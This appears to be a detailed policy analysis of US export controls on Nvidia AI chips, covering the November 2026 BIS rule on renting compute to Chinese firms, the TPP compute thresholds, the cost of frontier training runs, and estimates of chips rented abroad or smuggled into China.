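The strongest evidence of chips inside China concerns three companies tied to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that the companies bought nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips. The servers went to data centres in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Most of the chips were H100s and H200s, and only 28 were Blackwells. Some records linked the companies to her family's business network, but a family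 connection alone would not show that Megaspeed supplied the servers.

Nvidia replied that it had followed the rules and would improve its chip tracking. Jensen Huang told a US Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

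At eight GPUs per server, 400 servers would contain about 3,200 GPUs, or about 1 per cent of the low end of Epoch's estimate of smuggling to China in 2024 and 2025. Either most smuggling has gone undiscovered or Epoch's estimate is too high.

In May 2026, US authorities publicly accused a Bangkok company of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. The company has ties to Thailand's national AI programme. If the accusation is true, this case could involve more hardware than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

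Nvidia said in late November that it would require overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its chips. Such software could reveal that a server had moved from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia, but the location data would not show whether a server still in Malaysia was being used by a local university or by ByteDance.

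## What does US export law say about renting compute?

Until November 2026, US export law controlled where advanced chips went and who received them, but not who used them over a network. Since 19 November, a data centre has needed a licence to rent Chinese companies the computing power of more than about 760 H100s, or of a smaller number of newer chips. Remote use is still not an export in itself, so the new rule attaches a condition to the chips.

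### Why renting was not an export

US export rules apply to goods, software and technical know-how. An export usually means sending one of these out of the United States. A neocloud that rents out a GPU doesn't send anything, because the chip stays in its data centre.

In January 2009, BIS, the US export-control agency, issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud falls outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed a company to let foreigners use a program on its US server, as long as the users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

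TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan, and many of them never enter the United States. US export rules can still cover them, because the rules apply to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The United States can therefore require a licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia, or to transfer it from one Malaysian company to another. All the controls described below depend on this authority over the chip.

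### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that AI models trained on these chips could help to design weapons and improve surveillance. The same concerns applied to renting, since a rented GPU can train the same model as an owned one, but the rule did not cover it.

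The 2023 rule made two changes that mattered a great deal to the rental business. It extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It also introduced a headquarters test. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5 (a "D:5 company" here), wherever the chips are going. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would normally refuse licences for D:5 companies and approve those for other buyers outside the embargoed countries.

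Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were not among the countries to which chip exports needed a licence. A local company in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best GPUs without a licence and rent them to ByteDance, while ByteDance's own Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence that BIS would probably refuse. The headquarters test applied to whoever received the chips, and under the 2009 opinion a tenant did not count as receiving them.

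### The Diffusion Rule and the confusion it left behind

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before it took practical effect.

The Diffusion Rule had also moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test still applied. Chris McGuire thinks this loophole let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips.

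BIS took a year to settle the matter. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May 2026, confirmed that the headquarters test had applied continuously since November 2023. Exporters who had assumed otherwise might therefore have broken the law. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised companies to find out who ultimately owned their customers and to consider voluntarily reporting any past violations to BIS.

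A commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but the complaint seems fair.

The guidance dealt only with companies that acquire chips, so Chinese companies could still rent from someone else.

### Easier sales to China in January 2026

Meanwhile, BIS has relaxed its controls on some sales to China itself. Since 15 January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have judged each application to sell Nvidia's H200 or weaker chips to China on its merits. Previously, they refused such applications by default.

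The exporter must meet several conditions. Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. BIS was therefore already asking about remote users ten months before it controlled remote access more generally.

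The easier terms did not extend to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Johor. It could, however, rent the same chips in Johor without a licence. The B200 and B300 are too powerful to qualify for the easier terms, so renting abroad remained the obvious lawful way for a Chinese company to use them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

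Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS control remote access as well as exports. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers. According to the official summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill applies when a foreign person uses a network connection, such as the internet, to access an item under US jurisdiction.

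The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). BIS's easier terms for the H200 took effect three days later, so the House was voting to tighten export controls while the administration was loosening them. The bill then went to the Senate banking committee. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee (WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*). The House bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

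The November rule partly achieves the same thing without new legislation. It relies on BIS's existing power to control chips according to how people will use them, which leaves some gaps and some room for legal argument.

### Two controls in the November 2026 rule

The rule is 132 pages long and calls AI "super intelligence", a term from an executive order. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The 2018 act allows BIS to put a rule into effect before taking comments, and BIS has defended the practice in the past by arguing that advance notice gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

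The rule contains two separate controls on AI chips, which have different triggers and different exemptions.

| | Data-centre control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| When a licence is needed | The data centre will supply "significant" compute to D:5 companies | The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or changing hands there |
| Does the location matter? | No, a data centre in Norway or Japan can be covered | Yes |
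| Does it matter who rents the chips? | Yes | No |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the exporter reports the shipment |
| Main concern | Chinese companies training and running advanced models remotely | Diversion of the chips to unauthorised users |

The press report *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the data-centre control as a restriction on exports to data centres in countries under arms embargoes. Exports to those countries already needed a licence. The new control matters because it applies to data centres everywhere else.

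In these examples of how the controls work together, each operator knows in advance who will use the chips and has no other D:5 customers.

| Transaction | Data-centre control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft installs 5,000 B300s in Johor for American customers | No licence | Exempt, with a report |
| Microsoft installs the same GPUs but will rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba for model training | Licence | Exempt, with a report |
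| Indosat buys 100 B300s in Jakarta for Indonesian hospitals | No licence | Licence |
| A Norwegian neocloud buys 1,000 H100s for Oslo and will rent them to a Beijing AI developer | Licence | Does not apply |
| The same neocloud buys only 300 H100s for that developer | No licence | Does not apply |

Microsoft's exemption in Malaysia therefore doesn't let it supply Alibaba freely. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

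The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will judge applications under the data-centre control case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling chips to the same customers. If ByteDance wanted to buy B300s for a subsidiary in Thailand, BIS would start from a presumption of refusal, but if a Thai company applied to rent the same chips to ByteDance, BIS would consider the application on its merits.

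The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes the export classification for model weights, which was BIS's one specific control on them. That leaves BIS trying to control the computing that produces a model.

### How much compute is "significant"?

Compute becomes significant above 12,000,000 TPP in total. TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses to compare chips:

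TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Multiplying by the number of bits adjusts for chips doing more operations per second at lower precision. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits it performs about half as many, so its TPP is almost the same. If a chip's TPP varies with precision, the highest value counts.

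The headline speeds on Nvidia's data sheets often assume "sparse" data, which lets the chip skip part of the work. The export rules use the speed without this shortcut, which for the H100's 8-bit speed is half the 3,958 trillion operations per second on the data sheet. The table below uses Nvidia's published speeds, adjusted in this way.

| GPU | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
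|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200, in eight-GPU servers | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B200 generation, in GB200 racks | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300, in eight-GPU servers | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 223 |
| B300 generation, in GB300 racks | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

The January rule partly supports the figure of 15,832 TPP for the H200. It sets a limit of 21,000 TPP per chip for the easier terms and names the H200 as one that qualifies.

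The B300 uses up the allowance quickly because it is especially fast at 4-bit calculations. Under the TPP formula, each GPU in a GB300 rack counts as almost four H100s, compared with about two and a half under Epoch AI's conversion, which is based on 8-bit speed. 4-bit calculations are most useful for inference, so a customer that trains models at 8 or 16 bits gets less useful compute under the limit with B300s than with H100s.

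A rack holds 72 GPUs, so without a licence an operator could supply a D:5 company with up to four GB200 racks but only two GB300 racks. At the late-November price of $7.19 per GPU-hour, 222 B300s would cost the customer about $14 million a year. That many GPUs is plenty for a startup that wants to adapt existing models or serve a modest number of users.

The large deals reported before the rule were well above the limit. INF Tech's 2,304 GPUs in Jakarta amount to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the limit. Even the 300 servers used by the developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives would have been about three times the limit if each held eight H100s.

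The threshold is also lower than the one in the Diffusion Rule's exception for small purchases. That exception would have allowed each recipient 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to BIS, or about 1,700 H100s. It would have limited how many chips a company received in a year, though, while the new threshold concerns how much computing power the company's customers can use.

TPP measures speed, so a formula based on it doesn't count how long a rental lasts. It appears that renting 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed the threshold and renting 700 for five years would not, although the longer rental provides hundreds of times more computing. The formula is also hard to apply to sales by the token, because customers who pay for a model's output share the GPUs with other users and have no fixed number of chips to count. The rule covers "indirect" access to compute, so operators can't safely assume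 that such sales are exempt.

### Adding up sites and customers

An operator might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's work among several data centres. The rule limits this by adding together "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links.

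Suppose a neocloud rents a Shenzhen company 200 H100s at each of five sites. Each site supplies about 3.2 million TPP, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, however, their TPP is added together, and the neocloud needs a licence because the total is 15.8 million. Sharing only a billing system presumably doesn't link two sites, but most cloud companies connect their data centres to some extent, and it may be hard to say when they form a single whole.

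It is similarly unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to compute for "an entity" based in a D:5 country and in another to compute for "companies" based there. If ten Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s at the same data centre, none comes near the threshold alone but together they exceed it, so a cautious operator would add them up.

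Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the compute they supply to D:5 companies separate from the rest of their compute. It also recommends that the industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute, so both may change in a later version of the rule.

### Chips that are already installed

The rule also covers GPUs that reached a data centre before anyone planned to rent them to a D:5 company. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud bought 2,000 H100s for a local bank, the bank leaves in 2027, and a company in Shenzhen wants to rent 1,000 of them. US export rules treat a change in an item's use or user as a transfer within the country, even if the item doesn't move. The neocloud would therefore need a licence before accepting the new customer.

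The restriction applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase, such as a lender that takes over the cluster after a default. That makes the cluster a little less valuable as security for a loan, especially in a region where many of the likely tenants are Chinese.

A foreign server maker can't avoid the control by building the chips into its own product either. US export rules often exempt foreign-made items with only a small share of American parts, but this exemption doesn't apply when someone knows the chips are for a use the data-centre control restricts.

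Data centres that supplied significant compute to D:5 companies before publication must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. Johnson reports that the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the deadline applies to the data centres. Shipments on the way when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional 30-day allowance.

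An operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". The rule's introduction contains no threat to switch off existing clusters or take back their chips, so the restrictions will matter more to an operator that needs new GPUs every year than to one that plans to run its current GPUs until they wear out.

The control also seems to have a gap for chips in the United States. BIS describes it as covering data centres "wherever located", but the control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. Shipping a GPU from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. On this reading, a Chinese company could rent that GPU without triggering the control, as long as no other US restriction applied. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap by giving BIS power over remote access itself.

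### The exemption for recommender systems

The data-centre control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, the companies ByteDance rents from might have needed licences for it to keep running TikTok's feed on the same GPUs.

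Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so a company could rent 5,000 GPUs for its video feed and use some of them at night to train a chatbot. Because the exemption depends on the use, the cluster could need a licence only at night. An operator that rents out bare servers would have trouble noticing the change.

The exemption probably also covers some of the data centres facing the February deadline, because BIS mentions it immediately after the deadline in its introduction to the rule. A data centre that runs only TikTok's recommendations should therefore not need a licence, though its operator will want good evidence of what the customer is doing. The exemption does not apply to the five-country control, so an Indonesian company importing new GPUs for TikTok's feed still needs a licence for them.

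### Were past rentals legal?

Lawyers agree that the rule changes what data centres may do now, but they are less sure about the law before November. Wiley states that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access, and that the new rule only narrows BIS's old position. Renting below the threshold, for instance, remains largely outside the controls.

BIS appears to take a stricter view of at least some past deals. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS is right, some operators or their suppliers may have broken the law years before the new rule.

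The dispute probably depends on when a chip counts as being "for" a Chinese company. The headquarters test has covered chips for D:5 companies since 2023, even when the chips are in another country. In the INF Tech deal, the server maker Aivres had found the Chinese customer before Indosat bought the servers, so BIS could argue that the GPUs were for INF Tech all along and that Indosat was only holding them. The January 2026 rule refers to "remote end users", which suggests that a company can be a chip's end user without possessing it.

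The case against BIS seems stronger for ordinary rentals. BIS said in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that providing computing capacity was outside the rules, and operators had good reason to rely on them. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS restated the headquarters test without mentioning remote customers. Giving existing suppliers 90 days to get a licence would also be strange if they had needed one since 2023. BIS's case would be strongest where someone bought an entire cluster to order for one Chinese tenant.

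The answer matters even to operators that get a licence by February. An application has to explain what the data centre already supplies and to whom, so an operator could give BIS evidence for an enforcement case over its past conduct. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators and cloud companies to assess their enforcement risk promptly. Some may decide it is safer to drop their Chinese customers than to apply.

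## Who can get frontier-class compute by renting it?

Most companies can rent a few hundred GPUs, but very few can rent enough to train a leading model, which takes thousands of current chips and often more than ten thousand. Operators prefer to rent clusters of that size to rich customers who sign multi-year contracts. Chinese developers have nonetheless rented a lot of compute abroad, perhaps a quarter of all they use.

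### How much computing does a leading model take?

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

INF Tech's rented cluster in Jakarta has 2,304 chips of the GB200 type. Each can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If they achieve 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

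2,304 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A data centre can rent Chinese customers a cluster of up to 12 million TPP without a US licence. At 16 bits, that limit allows 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, the speed of 300 GB200 chips. By the same formula, such a cluster performs about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A cluster of B300s at the same limit performs only about 1.6 × 10²⁴, because the B300's high TPP comes from its 4-bit speed.

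| Cluster | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the licence threshold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| INF Tech's, in Jakarta | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 50 days | 16 months |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips, in Malaysia | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 32 days |

Training at 8 bits could cut these times by up to half.

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so OpenAI or Google may need more compute for an equally good model.

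Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, an informed outsider, guesses that they may have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Nesov uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for the first version of Fable 5, and suggests that methods developed since then could produce a comparable model with about 10²⁶.

So 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable benchmark for a leading American model in late 2026. On the assumptions above, reaching it in 90 days takes about 12,900 GB200 chips, five to six times as many as INF Tech rented.

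Chinese developers have published more about their older models. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, took about 3.0 × 10²⁴. A cluster at the licence threshold could do as much computation as V3's training required in about four months.

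The Chinese models of 2026 probably took much more compute to train than Kimi K2. But even ten times Kimi K2's total would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which about 3,900 GB200 chips could perform in 90 days. A cluster like INF Tech's may therefore be close to what a leading Chinese developer needs for a single training run, though it is small for an American developer at the frontier.

But the main run is only part of the work. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The 12,900 chips equal about 32,000 H100s, less than 3 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A company that rented only enough for the final run would have to get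 everything right the first time, and would then need more chips to serve its customers.

Smaller renters can also improve models through reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same score for predicting text, the main measure of the first stage, but their scores on Anthropic's broad index of abilities rose from 130 to 140.5. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers, which separate groups of servers can do. A developer with a good base model can therefore improve it a lot without renting one enormous cluster.

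### What have the largest developers reserved?

In 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta announced neocloud contracts worth about $67 billion. The table converts each contract's value to a number of GPUs at $2.20 to $3.10 per GPU-hour, the approximate range for long contracts signed that year.

| Customer | Provider | Value | Length | Rough number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | about 5 years | 165,000–230,000 |
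| Microsoft | Nebius | $17.4 billion | about 5 years | 130,000–180,000 |
| Meta | CoreWeave | up to $14.2 billion | about 6 years | 85,000–125,000 |
| Microsoft | IREN | $9.7 billion | 5 years | 70,000–100,000 |
| Meta | Nebius | about $3 billion | 5 years | 20,000–30,000 |

Together these contracts would cover roughly 470,000 to 670,000 GPUs, enough for at least 36 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The customers will use much of this capacity to serve models rather than train them, and Microsoft rents some of it to its own customers.

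The OpenAI and Meta contracts were worth about two-thirds of CoreWeave's $55.6 billion backlog in September 2025. The backlog had grown to $132.5 billion a year later, so the table understates what large customers have now reserved.

Anthropic rents compute mainly from Google and Amazon, and it has rented chips from SpaceX on 90 days' notice. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York, which the neocloud Fluidstack would build. If that sum includes the chips, it would pay for about a gigawatt at Nvidia's estimate of $50 million per megawatt.

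OpenAI likewise gets much of its compute from larger companies, including from Oracle's 824-megawatt site in Abilene, so neoclouds are an additional source for both developers. Microsoft and Meta together own millions of H100-equivalents, and renting from a neocloud quickly gets them more power and chips than they can install themselves.

### What can a start-up rent?

A start-up has little trouble renting older chips in small numbers. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, 64 H100s cost about $128,000 a month. Those GPUs are plenty for adapting an open-weight model to a particular job, but they perform only about 7 × 10²² operations in a month, less than a thousandth of the number used in a leading American training run.

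A start-up that wants to train a leading model needs about 12,900 chips for 90 days. The table shows the cost by contract length, at 2026 prices. The one-year and six-year prices are for the GB300, which has about the same 16-bit speed as the GB200.

| Commitment | Price per GPU-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, at CoreWeave's rate for short contracts | $9.10 | $250 million |
| One year | $6.75 | $760 million |
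| Six years | $4.00 | $2.7 billion |

A well-funded start-up could afford $250 million, but it may not find anyone to sell it a 90-day contract of this size, since few neoclouds offered even one-year terms in mid-2026. Having to rent for a full year can triple the cost of a training run, unless the start-up can use or sublet the chips for the remaining months.

A start-up renting compute may have to wait, since new B300 orders were still taking 26 to 40 weeks in late November. But by then Asian operators needed to replace their Chinese customers, so a start-up willing to use a cluster in Johor may find a better deal than one that insists on Texas.

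The longer-term outlook is worse for small customers. In the Epoch AI analysis *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. If that continues, start-ups will be bidding for compute against companies with far more money.

The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some inference startups are buying chips because they are finding it harder to get enough capacity for their customers. These companies used to lease all their capacity and resell it as model access.

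The prices also favour buying. Renting a B300 for a year at $7.19 an hour costs about $63,000. Buying one costs about $100,000 upfront, plus $14,300 a year to run, on the assumptions used earlier for a neocloud. The purchase pays for itself in about two years if the chip is always busy. It would take nearly five years to pay for itself if the alternative were a six-year contract at $4.00 an hour. Inference start-ups can seldom predict their sales well enough to sign such a contract, so they have more reason to buy than OpenAI does.

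A start-up that owns chips takes on the risks of a neocloud without the long-term customer contracts. It has to find the money, a building and people to repair the machines, and if rental prices halve, its competitors can rent chips for less than it paid. Buying makes most sense for the part of its workload that is constant.

### What do universities and governments rent?

India has gone furthest in using rental as public policy. Its government signed up private data-centre companies rather than building one national supercomputer, and it subsidises the price for researchers and start-ups. In late 2025 it said the programme offered more than 38,000 GPUs at about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour each. The total includes several types of chip, some much weaker than an H100.

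The Indian start-up Sarvam AI was to get 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national language model. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than INF Tech's cluster could perform in 90 days. A government can therefore rent enough compute for a serious model if it gives one developer a large share of the programme, but other applicants then have to wait or use weaker chips.

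Britain and the European Union have mostly bought their own machines. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000. A project with sole use of the machine for 90 days could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations on Isambard-AI or about 7 × 10²⁵ on JUPITER. But many research groups share each machine, and JUPITER also runs climate models and other scientific work.

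The United States began piloting a National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot combines time on government supercomputers with company contributions, including $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. At the October 2026 price, those credits would rent about 830 H100s for a year. That is useful for hundreds of small studies, but when it is divided across the whole country, no university gets enough to train a large model.

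Canada has a C$300 million fund to help smaller companies pay for compute. Such funds also help neoclouds by bringing them customers whose bills the government partly pays.

Universities rarely need 10²⁶ operations, since researchers can study or adapt an open-weight model with a few dozen GPUs. But they cannot independently repeat the largest training runs, and no public programme described here would let them.

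### How much do Chinese developers rent abroad?

The best available estimate, published in October 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is that Chinese AI companies got about 24 per cent of their compute by renting abroad and 22 per cent from smuggled chips, according to 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese AI compute | 4.6 million H100e | 8.8 million H100e |
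| Rented abroad | 1.0 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
| Share rented abroad | 22% | 32% |

The shares in the last row come from dividing the rounded totals, and the first is slightly below IFP's 24 per cent. Under the forecast, offshore rental would have supplied 43 per cent of the H100e that Chinese companies were to add in 2027 (1.8 million of 4.2 million). A restriction on rental therefore threatens their expansion more than their current operations.

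정 presents the 46 per cent from rental and smuggling as China's dependence on Nvidia. The true dependence is probably higher, because the other 54 per cent would include the many Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully, as well as domestic chips.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, likewise writes that rented and smuggled chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The article came out a month after IFP's estimate and may be based on it, so it adds little independent confirmation.

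IFP's total of a million H100e does not look implausible when checked against reported deals. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At the price Indosat paid, that would buy about 107,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to 270,000 H100s. Four suppliers of that size would account for IFP's total. The check is rough, because Megaspeed probably had many older chips too, and some of its servers may have gone to China.

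The reported Alibaba and ByteDance deals cover training, research and service to customers outside China, but nobody seems to have published how the compute is split between training and inference. The million H100e in IFP's figure could in theory perform 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so a large part of that compute is presumably used to serve users or run experiments.

Renting also has drawbacks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes Chinese companies negotiating in early 2026 to rent Nvidia's next generation of chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Insiders said that renting the previous generation had been expensive and awkward. Renters might have to queue, could not freely customise the systems, and depended on someone else's construction schedule. The article also mentions the delay in sending data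 across borders, but this matters little once the training data has arrived.

Access was already narrowing before the US rule took effect. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers. That would still leave Chinese companies up to 49 per cent of a partner's business but would rule out a data centre built entirely for ByteDance.

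Money limits Chinese developers too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and puts its buildout at only 15 to 20 per cent of American investment. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have had to spend far more to match the reservations made by OpenAI and Microsoft.

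### Does overseas compute explain recent Chinese models?

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models on benchmarks. A White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a few days later BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies access Nvidia chips abroad.

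Stanciuc writes that Kimi K3 showed Chinese companies could still legally access Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The benchmark scores alone do not show this, because a model's performance is weak evidence of where its developer trained it. Domestic chips, smuggled chips, better methods or imitation of American models could each have contributed to the scores.

**Domestic chips.** Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Cottier, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that it has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, the site in Abilene would have about a million H100 equivalents. If Colossus 2 has at least as much compute, Horinger has at least 70,000 H100 equivalents, more than twice the 32,000 needed to complete a 10²⁶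 FLOP training run in 90 days.

The shortage of domestic chips does not rule out a large training run on them, but the practical difficulties are a greater obstacle. Training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, the analyst Poe Zhao told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times. Huawei's chips may also achieve less than 40 per cent of their peak speed, and Huawei's customers have to share them. Some companies had overcome these problems on a smaller scale by 2025. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own chips to continue training an existing model, and Ant Group trained a model on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). Domestic chips can explain part of China's progress, but Chinese developers would hardly go to the trouble of renting abroad if those chips met all their needs.

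**Smuggled chips.** IFP's 22 per cent would be about a million H100e, almost as much as Chinese companies rent. Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. Juniewicz shows in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This evidence is not conclusive, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. At Indosat's price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 74,000 Blackwell GPUs.

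Malaysia is only one route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and other data to identify three ways that restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading developer, had built a new model with thousands of chips taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called the allegation "far-fetched".

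Smuggled chips have an advantage for training because the developer fully controls them. A particular model could therefore have been trained on smuggled chips as plausibly as on rented ones, and the White House accused Moonshot of using both.

Chinese developers have found ways to do more with each GPU. A model generating text stores intermediate results for every earlier token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses these results, so a GPU can handle longer texts or more users. DeepSeek also simplified reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, which removes the second model that older methods needed to estimate how well the first should be doing. Instead, the model produces several answers to each question, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average.

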